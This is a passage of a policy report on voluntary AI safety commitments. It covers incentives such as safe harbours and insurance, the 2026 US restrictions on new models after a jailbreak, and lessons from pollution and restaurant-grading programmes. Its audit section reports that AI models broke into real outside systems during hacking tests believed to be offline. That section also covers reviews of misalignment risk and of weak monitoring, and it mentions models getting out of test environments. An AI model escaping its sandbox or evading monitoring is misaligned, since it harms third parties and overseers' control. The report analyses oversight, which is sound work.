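Making this help conditional would be awkward, because withholding warnings about hackers from companies with poor governance would make the most careless companies the easiest to rob. Warnings should probably go to every company, and the reward could be extra help, such as staff who work with the company to improve its security. Money is also short. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year.

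### California's missing safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813 originally proposed one. In the 2025 version, state-approved private organisations would have certified developers, giving them an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The defence wouldn't have covered intentional misconduct.

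Such a defence could be worth millions of dollars a year to a developer. If a developer expects a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, its expected loss is $10 million a year. A defence that halved that chance would save it an expected $5 million a year, enough to cover the $5 million duty in the earlier example. The state would spend very little, but an injured person who would have won without the defence might get nothing.

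How well a safe harbour works also depends heavily on the certifier. A lax certifier could sell protection to companies that have done little work, and even a good one gives companies less reason to deal with dangers that the certifier's checklist leaves out. The defence should therefore lapse if a company broke its own framework or hid evidence from the auditor, although a court may need years to establish either.

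California's legislators kept the auditors in the bill but removed the defence that would have rewarded companies for taking part. The Senate's list of the bill's provisions in January 2026 no longer included the defence, and the industry group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Removing the defence didn't satisfy either side, as both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed that version.

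Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the state has until 2028 to work out how to designate qualified auditors. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework.

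An audit may still help a company in court. Wildeford explains that when judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers hire auditors, a developer without one looks careless, which gives the remaining developers a reason to join even without a safe harbour. But the same rule can also discourage companies from making promises, because a published promise that the company later breaks is useful evidence for anyone suing it.

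### Lighter supervision, investors and insurers

Regulators can also reward good conduct with lighter oversight. Members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme could report less often and get more flexible air permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). For frontier AI, the EU's Code of Practice offers signatories an easier way to show compliance. In the US, a draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, went further by combining mandatory independent audits with a ban on state laws about AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Companies would have accepted stricter checks in return for a single set of rules.

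A government can only relax supervision that it already carries out. California doesn't routinely inspect AI companies' safety practices, so it has few inspections to waive. Rewarding companies with lighter supervision is also risky if the regulator chooses them by the quality of their documents, because the companies that write best would then get the least scrutiny.

Investors and insurers could put pressure on companies without any government spending. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledges that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could cause real harm, according to Duball. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. Investors who worry about such cases might ask who is responsible for risk and whether anyone audits how it is managed. But a warning in a prospectus also protects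 the company from later claims that it misled investors, so it doesn't show that investors have demanded better governance.

Insurance could give companies a more direct reason to improve. If an insurer expected a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, it would have to charge at least $10 million a year. If an outside audit convinced it that the chance was only 0.5%, it could charge $5 million less. But nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to estimate these chances, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer or developer can pay. Insurers are therefore more likely to help with ordinary accidents than with the severe risks that safety frameworks are meant to address.

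### How Washington restricted new models in 2026

The power to take a company's best product off the market is stronger than any of these rewards, and in 2026 the US government showed that it had this power. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House reportedly started by asking the company not to give more people access (covered in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*).

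On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that created a voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

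Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get round those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

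In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter had given no details of the danger. The company believed that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

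The government's concern was reasonable. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have given anyone similar abilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale for measuring that. A source told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

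On 26 June, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without issuing a directive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day, after nearly three weeks. In a letter, the Commerce Secretary reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

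The joining model explains OpenAI's choice fairly well. A developer that saw only a small chance of government intervention in May had a vivid example of it by the end of June. With the earlier numbers, the $40 million commitment is worth accepting without any reward once the developer puts the chance of intervention above 40%.

But the government used this pressure to get early access to models, better defences against jailbreaks and a say in release dates. The reported agreement with Anthropic didn't require the company to publish who makes decisions about risk, or to let an auditor check. Officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The restrictions show that a government can change a frontier developer's conduct within weeks, but they gave the public little new information about how companies manage risk.

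### When a request is no longer voluntary

Whether a request is voluntary depends partly on what happens to a company that refuses. The company has a real choice if it only misses out on a reward, such as praise or a contract it had no right to, but the request is closer to an order if the company loses something it could otherwise have kept, such as the freedom to sell a lawful product.

By that test, the June review was voluntary on paper. The licensing clause limits how officials can read one section of the order but leaves their separate power over exports intact. A developer that declined to share a model in July had to wonder whether it would receive a letter like Anthropic's. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the order in its title as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

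Officials described their own role inconsistently. The Commerce Secretary wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model.

A request backed by a threat should not always count as compulsory. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies volunteer because they face the threat of a law, and legislators are entitled to pass laws. But usually a legislature debates a bill in public, the law applies to everyone, and companies can challenge it in court. A directive sent to one company on a Friday evening without specific reasons has none of these protections.

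Secrecy has made the review harder to defend. The government finished its detailed framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers can do little to challenge the government's decision that a model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the rules, so large companies could prepare for a review whose rules smaller rivals hadn't seen.

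A compulsory rule can leave companies with more freedom than a system that is called voluntary. An order by President Biden required developers to share safety test results with the government, which a company could do by sending in a report. President Trump scrapped that requirement as part of his deregulation. Under the voluntary system that followed, one company had to switch off its best model and another had to delay a release.

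A government that keeps such a power in reserve should publish the grounds for using it, give the company its reasons in writing and allow a quick appeal to someone independent. It should also promise not to treat a refusal to join as evidence of danger. The procedure can be public even though some details of hacking tests have to stay secret.

### Whether rewards buy only paperwork

Critics of rewards have good reason to worry that companies will take the reward and skip the work. In the first example, a developer makes a commitment that will cost it $40 million in return for a $15 million reward and the removal of a threat, which is worth another $30 million to it. If it cheats, it saves $40 million. If the government catches it, withdraws the reward and renews the threat, the developer loses $45 million. It will therefore keep its promise only if the chance of being caught is at least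 89%. Few governments could detect broken promises that reliably today.

The best response is for a government to withhold the reward until an outside auditor has confirmed a year of good conduct, so that a company that did nothing would have to fool the auditor to get it. The government should also favour rewards that it can end or let lapse, such as contracts and safe harbours, over praise, which is hard to take back. Adding a fine or a public finding of misconduct would further increase what a company could lose by cheating. If the total loss were $80 million, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

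The other worry is that voluntary promises delay laws, which is what companies want if they join mainly to avoid a mandate. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) wondered whether the White House commitments would help to build regulation or block it. Duball calls the September 2026 Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and Congress can't agree on.

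Wildeford replies that voluntary practice gives legislators evidence about what works, and points out that airlines adopted safety standards before regulators made them binding. California's law supports this, since it made companies' voluntary frameworks compulsory. But aviation had decades to make that change. Wildeford accepts that there may be less time with AI, and that a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from a first mistake.

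A government can count voluntary work towards a later law instead of promising to hold off legislation. Suppose the developer faces a 30% chance of a $100 million mandate whether or not it joins, but the $40 million commitment would cover $60 million of the mandate's cost. Joining would then save the developer $18 million on average, so a $22 million reward would be enough to persuade it. That is more than the $10 million needed when the government gives up the mandate, but the legislature can still legislate.

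## What disclosure and voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

The oldest government commitments on frontier AI date from 2023, which is too recent to show whether companies that join a programme behave better or only write better documents. Other industries have run similar programmes for decades. Much of the best evidence comes from American factories, because a federal law requires them to report their toxic pollution whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme.

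### Publishing pollution figures

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. Under the law, a factory with at least ten full-time employees that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds it releases each year. The law doesn't limit this pollution, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

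For a fixed list of chemicals, the reported total fell 45%, from 4.0 billion pounds in 1988 to 2.2 billion in 1996 (EPA 1999). Embarrassment probably explains some of this drop. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how, after an advertisement named leading polluters, the most prominent ones immediately went to the EPA and pledged to improve.

The size of the real fall is disputed. In *Toxic Substances* (1994), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found it difficult to tell whether the reductions were valid and permanent. Factories sometimes changed how they estimated their waste from one year to the next. The totals also left out waste sent for recycling or burned for energy, so a factory could lower its figure by redirecting waste to those uses rather than producing less. *Assessing the Accuracy of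 Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, which didn't always show the large drops that factories had reported.

The reported figures had some basis in fact, though. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) found that prenatal exposure to reported releases led to shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, which would be unlikely if the figures were invented.

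Even the real part of the fall may have had other causes. Every factory above the thresholds had to report, so researchers have no obvious group of similar factories to compare them with, and other pollution laws were tightening at the same time. *What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior from the TRI* explains that researchers can't remove the effect of those laws by ignoring the chemicals they cover. A refinery that changes its process to comply with a clean-air rule, for example, may also release less of a chemical the rule doesn't cover.

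### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Each company could set its own target or none, and could leave without penalty. Those that joined got certificates, some technical help and a mention in EPA reports. About 1,300 companies joined, only 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the releases because the EPA had concentrated on the biggest polluters.

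Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early, and the EPA gave most of the credit to the participants. Its final figures, in millions of pounds, allow a rough check:

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Change, 1990 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | −55% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | −36% |
| All companies | 1,496 | 1,265 | 672 | −47% |

More than a quarter of the fall in releases since 1988 came before the programme started. If participants had then cut their releases only as fast as non-participants, they would have released about 477 million pounds in 1995 instead of 338 million. The difference of 139 million pounds is about a sixth of the total fall. Even that may overstate the programme's effect, since companies already planning to cut pollution had an easy reason to join. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because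 they damage the ozone layer.

Economists have tried to separate the programme's effect from these other causes, and they disagree. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) adjusted for differences between chemical companies that joined and those that didn't, and found that joining significantly reduced releases from 1991 to 1993. Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturers and found a much larger effect. They estimated that the programme's cumulative reductions exceeded 45% of participants' average releases in 1990, with at least 70% of the effect in the first year.

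Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found that the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme had no effect on pollution. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its factories had signed up, so Vidovic and Khanna compared factories within participating companies. The 126 factories that had signed up cut their releases by 46%, and the 1,908 that hadn't cut theirs by 43%. This small difference disappeared after statistical controls were applied. The comparison could miss an effect if head offices told all their factories to cut pollution, but Vidovic and Khanna also found no effect in a larger sample that included companies outside the programme. However, Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used factory-level data and found that participants did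 cut releases faster.

If the programme did work, fear of inspectors is a more likely reason than pressure from customers. Innes and Sam found that companies with more past inspections and enforcement actions were more likely to join, while companies that sold directly to consumers were not. The EPA had said members would get no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a company's factories by 37% and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%.

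An unofficial reward like this is risky because companies can receive it without earning it. The 186 companies that missed their own numerical targets released about 1% more in 1995 than in 1990, and the programme had no way to penalise them.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after events such as the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually but set no numerical targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the first major study, the association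 had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more toxic than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type, since big factories usually pollute more than small ones, and measured how far the factory was above or below the prediction.

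Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the programme. The association could therefore truthfully report a large improvement, even though the study found no sign that membership had caused it.

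The main challenge to this study is that companies chose whether to join the programme. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution might join to learn from others, and its slow progress would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, also criticised the study's production data, in which a factory whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

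Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factories that had become members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, if pressure from local officials to clean up a plant in New Jersey persuaded Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, Dow's plant in Louisiana would become a member too, though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That increase would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress in reducing pollution.

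This estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. According to the working paper, members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members, so members improved faster in the uncorrected data. The method also assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't use what it learned in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana. It seems safe to say that researchers haven't shown that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but the claim that it increased pollution is less certain.

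By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still avoid losses of $180 million a year.

One possible explanation is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it and embarrassing for its competitors, while ordinary pollution rarely makes the news. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. Members of that body therefore had a shared interest in preventing accidents, or at least in persuading outsiders that they were doing so.

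In 2005 the association began requiring outside certification, a check that had been missing. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 factories before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions either. Certifiers examined how companies managed safety and pollution, and a factory can have an orderly management system and still have high emissions.

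### A regulator behind the nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies also set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and it seems to have worked much better. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees described the federal nuclear regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

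The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to rivals. Rees's evidence is a detailed history with no comparison group, so it can't show how much each of these conditions mattered. King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes generally combine an outside threat with impartial checks.

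### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Customers have more power over restaurants than over chemical plants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, people often cited this as an example of how a simple public grade can protect people from harm.

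Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using better hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they tested for the same effect in other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found it there too.

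The reanalysis leaves no good evidence that the grades made people healthier. Diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A, and some kitchens may well have become cleaner. But higher scores don't prove that kitchens improved, because inspectors have a reason to be lenient when they know that one more point will turn a B into an A.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Voluntary programmes work better under an outside threat, and this is the lesson that transfers best to AI. Such a threat is the clearest difference between the nuclear and chemical programmes, and the most plausible explanation for any success that 33/50 had. Having few companies also helps, because a government can deal with each of the 20 Seoul signatories individually, which the EPA could not do with 10,000 polluters. But competition makes a voluntary programme harder to make work in AI than in nuclear power, so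 the threat also has to reach companies that don't join.

Poor grades are much less likely to drive customers away from AI companies than from restaurants. A diner who sees a C for hygiene in the window risks getting ill and can eat next door instead. The severe harms from AI would mostly fall on people other than the customer, and a business that has built its software around one model can't switch so easily. A public grade alone therefore probably won't change what most people buy.

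Safety frameworks, like the Responsible Care codes, mostly describe what a company will do, so it would help if companies also published comparable numbers, such as how many promised tests they finished on time, how many days they took to fix a serious flaw, and how often a model got out of its test environment. These numbers can mislead, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. The Toxics Release Inventory shows why a government also needs its own measurements. An AI testing institute could provide these, as the EPA's air monitors do, by running its own tests on a sample of models and comparing the results with companies' reports.

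Governments can't judge whether a programme works by waiting for harm statistics. Suppose AI companies together have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a programme halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with the programme and 82% without it, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence of success. Researchers studying Los Angeles had far more cases of illness to count, and one outbreak still misled them. The statistical methods used on 3,606 factories are also of little use with 20 AI companies.

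A government would have to examine what each company does before and after the programme begins. The 33/50 figures would have been very misleading without the data from 1988 to 1990. For AI, officials could record which companies already have a risk officer, an internal auditor and a rule for halting a release, and then credit the programme only with later changes. They should make the same record for companies that don't join, because new laws or customer demands could also change everyone's behaviour.

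Governments shouldn't supervise a company less closely because it has joined a voluntary programme, since the dirtier chemical companies were the most likely to join Responsible Care. Nobody has shown that the riskiest AI developers are more likely to sign commitments, but they would have similar reasons to want protection from scrutiny.

The accident results are more encouraging, because AI companies also share a reputation. If one company's model caused a disaster, the public would probably blame the whole industry, so competitors have a reason to share warnings and safety methods. This incentive is weaker for problems that outsiders can't see, such as managers routinely overruling a safety team. A voluntary programme may therefore do more to prevent public accidents than to improve companies' internal governance, which a government would have to check directly if it wanted improvement.

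## Checking whether companies keep their commitments

A government checking on an AI company needs to find out whether the company published a safety framework, whether it later weakened the framework, whether it followed it, and whether following it reduced the risk. Anyone can check the company's website for the framework, and a reader who kept an old copy can see which promises have changed. Finding out whether staff kept a promise usually requires internal records. Even those records may not show that the promise made anyone safer, because a company can fully comply with a rule that doesn't reduce risk.

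### Which Seoul signatories have published

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of these frameworks, shows which of the 20 companies had published one as of March 2025.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
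| Something narrower published (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI's document was still a draft. IBM had only summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

SaferAI's count in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was the same in December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (Z.ai), and its index didn't grade the other four companies that had lacked one. So about 60% of the signatories have published a framework, which is the easiest commitment to check.

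Some of the six companies have better excuses than others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only in the month of the deadline, but Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and did publish. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, so Inflection may have had little work left for a framework to cover. Mistral doesn't have that excuse, because it has kept releasing models. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, but sending a framework to the EU's AI Office doesn't fulfil a promise to publish one.

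### What companies did after signing at the White House

The White House commitments are older and cover more kinds of conduct, so they give a better idea of whether companies do what they promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes/no indicators. They took the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments. For example, they turned the promise on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

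A company got a point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

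Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, with an average score of 17%. That average implies that the 16 companies together earned eight of the 48 points available across the promise's three indicators. Eleven of the companies earned no points.

Those zeros are hard to interpret, because only the commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would get the same zero as a company that left its weights on an unprotected server. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The seven original signatories also limited their promises to models more powerful than any released by July 2023, so a company that never built such a model could have kept its promises without doing anything.

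Wang and colleagues think it is still fair to score companies on what they disclose, since companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or finances. For example, a company could publish how many outside security tests it commissioned in a year without describing its defences.

The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. It has no scores from before July 2023, which are needed to tell new practices from existing ones, and none for similar companies that never signed. Early signatories may have scored higher simply because the White House first approached the companies that were already doing the most.

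Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that want new commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Target each commitment.** A company that trains models and one that only builds products on them should make different promises.
- **Let the public verify the result.** Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing, with what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it.

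The six-month report would have taken little effort, and it would have made most of the zeros much easier to interpret. A company would have had to state whether it had an insider-threat programme, even if it kept the details secret.

Outsiders can catch some broken promises without special access. In July 2025, they noticed that xAI had released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised. The company published a model card in August, about six weeks after customers started using the model. xAI could argue that its framework was still a draft, but it had let the Seoul hosts and everyone else treat that draft as its published policy. A promise to publish results "on or before the day of release" would have left less room for dispute.

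### Weaker promises to pause

A revised framework is weaker if it permits something the old version forbade. By this test, three leading companies have weakened their promises about when they would stop.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
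| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | April 2025: safeguard high-risk models before release, but possibly relax the requirements if a rival releases one without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: a response plan that "may" include putting development or deployment on hold |

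Anthropic's policy changed the most. Its 2023 policy required the company to stop if it was in second place with inadequate safeguards, while its 2026 policy lets it continue. Google DeepMind's change is smaller than it looks, because its 2024 wording already let the company take another protective step instead of pausing.

Meta's February 2025 framework promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Meta and the three companies in the table had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason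 for caution about their grades, but anyone can check whether the commitments changed by comparing the companies' earlier and later texts.

The companies' reasons mostly concern their competitors. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI said it would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly, and that it would still keep its safeguards more protective.

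Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's change in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode criticised it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and summarises Amodei's defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic raises industry standards far more effectively when it is at the frontier, and listed safety measures that had cost it a lot commercially, such as strict biological safeguards.

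Companies have some reason to make a promise to pause depend on what competitors do, since a careful company that stops alone may only lose ground to a careless one. But such a promise is useful to outsiders only because it binds the company when it has the most to lose by pausing. Conditions that refer to competitors also mean that one reckless release could let several companies relax their commitments at once. SaferAI raised a similar concern about companies that measure risk relative to their competitors.

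Outsiders need to be able to see when a company changes its commitments, whether or not the change is justified. SaferAI found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. It argued that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an observer can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### What an auditor can see

A third-party auditor with access to internal evidence can go beyond reading a company's framework and find out whether a promised test took place, whether it was any good, and what managers did with the result. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best public examples, partly because METR gained more access over the year.

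Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its current models is low. The February 2026 report covered the risk that a model could automate research and development, and relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Other evidence, including its own tests, led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

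In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment (here, a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one.

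They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only the published text could not have learned this.

The October review was still fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on what Anthropic had written, so they could judge its argument but couldn't check the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

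METR had much better access for its next review, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it doubted Anthropic's judgement on whether its models had reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed it.

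Anthropic gave METR this deeper access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason for secrecy, arguably even a safety reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. METR did at least publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

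Preparing for an audit can turn up problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests that staff believed had no internet connection. In August, while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, it noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

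These reviews don't show whether frameworks reduce risk. If a company's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safeguards haven't really been tested yet. A better test is to attack the safeguards. If a model gives useful help with 80 of 100 dangerous requests when its safeguards are off, but only four when they are on, the safeguards clearly reduce dangerous help, at least for those requests. Determined attackers will try others, so testers would have to keep inventing new attacks and repeat the test for each major model.

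### Who chooses the auditor

METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Other companies are willing to cooperate too. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

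Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's findings were quite critical, so these ties don't seem to have silenced it. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes a review. This puts METR under much the same pressure as a paid assessor that could lose a customer.

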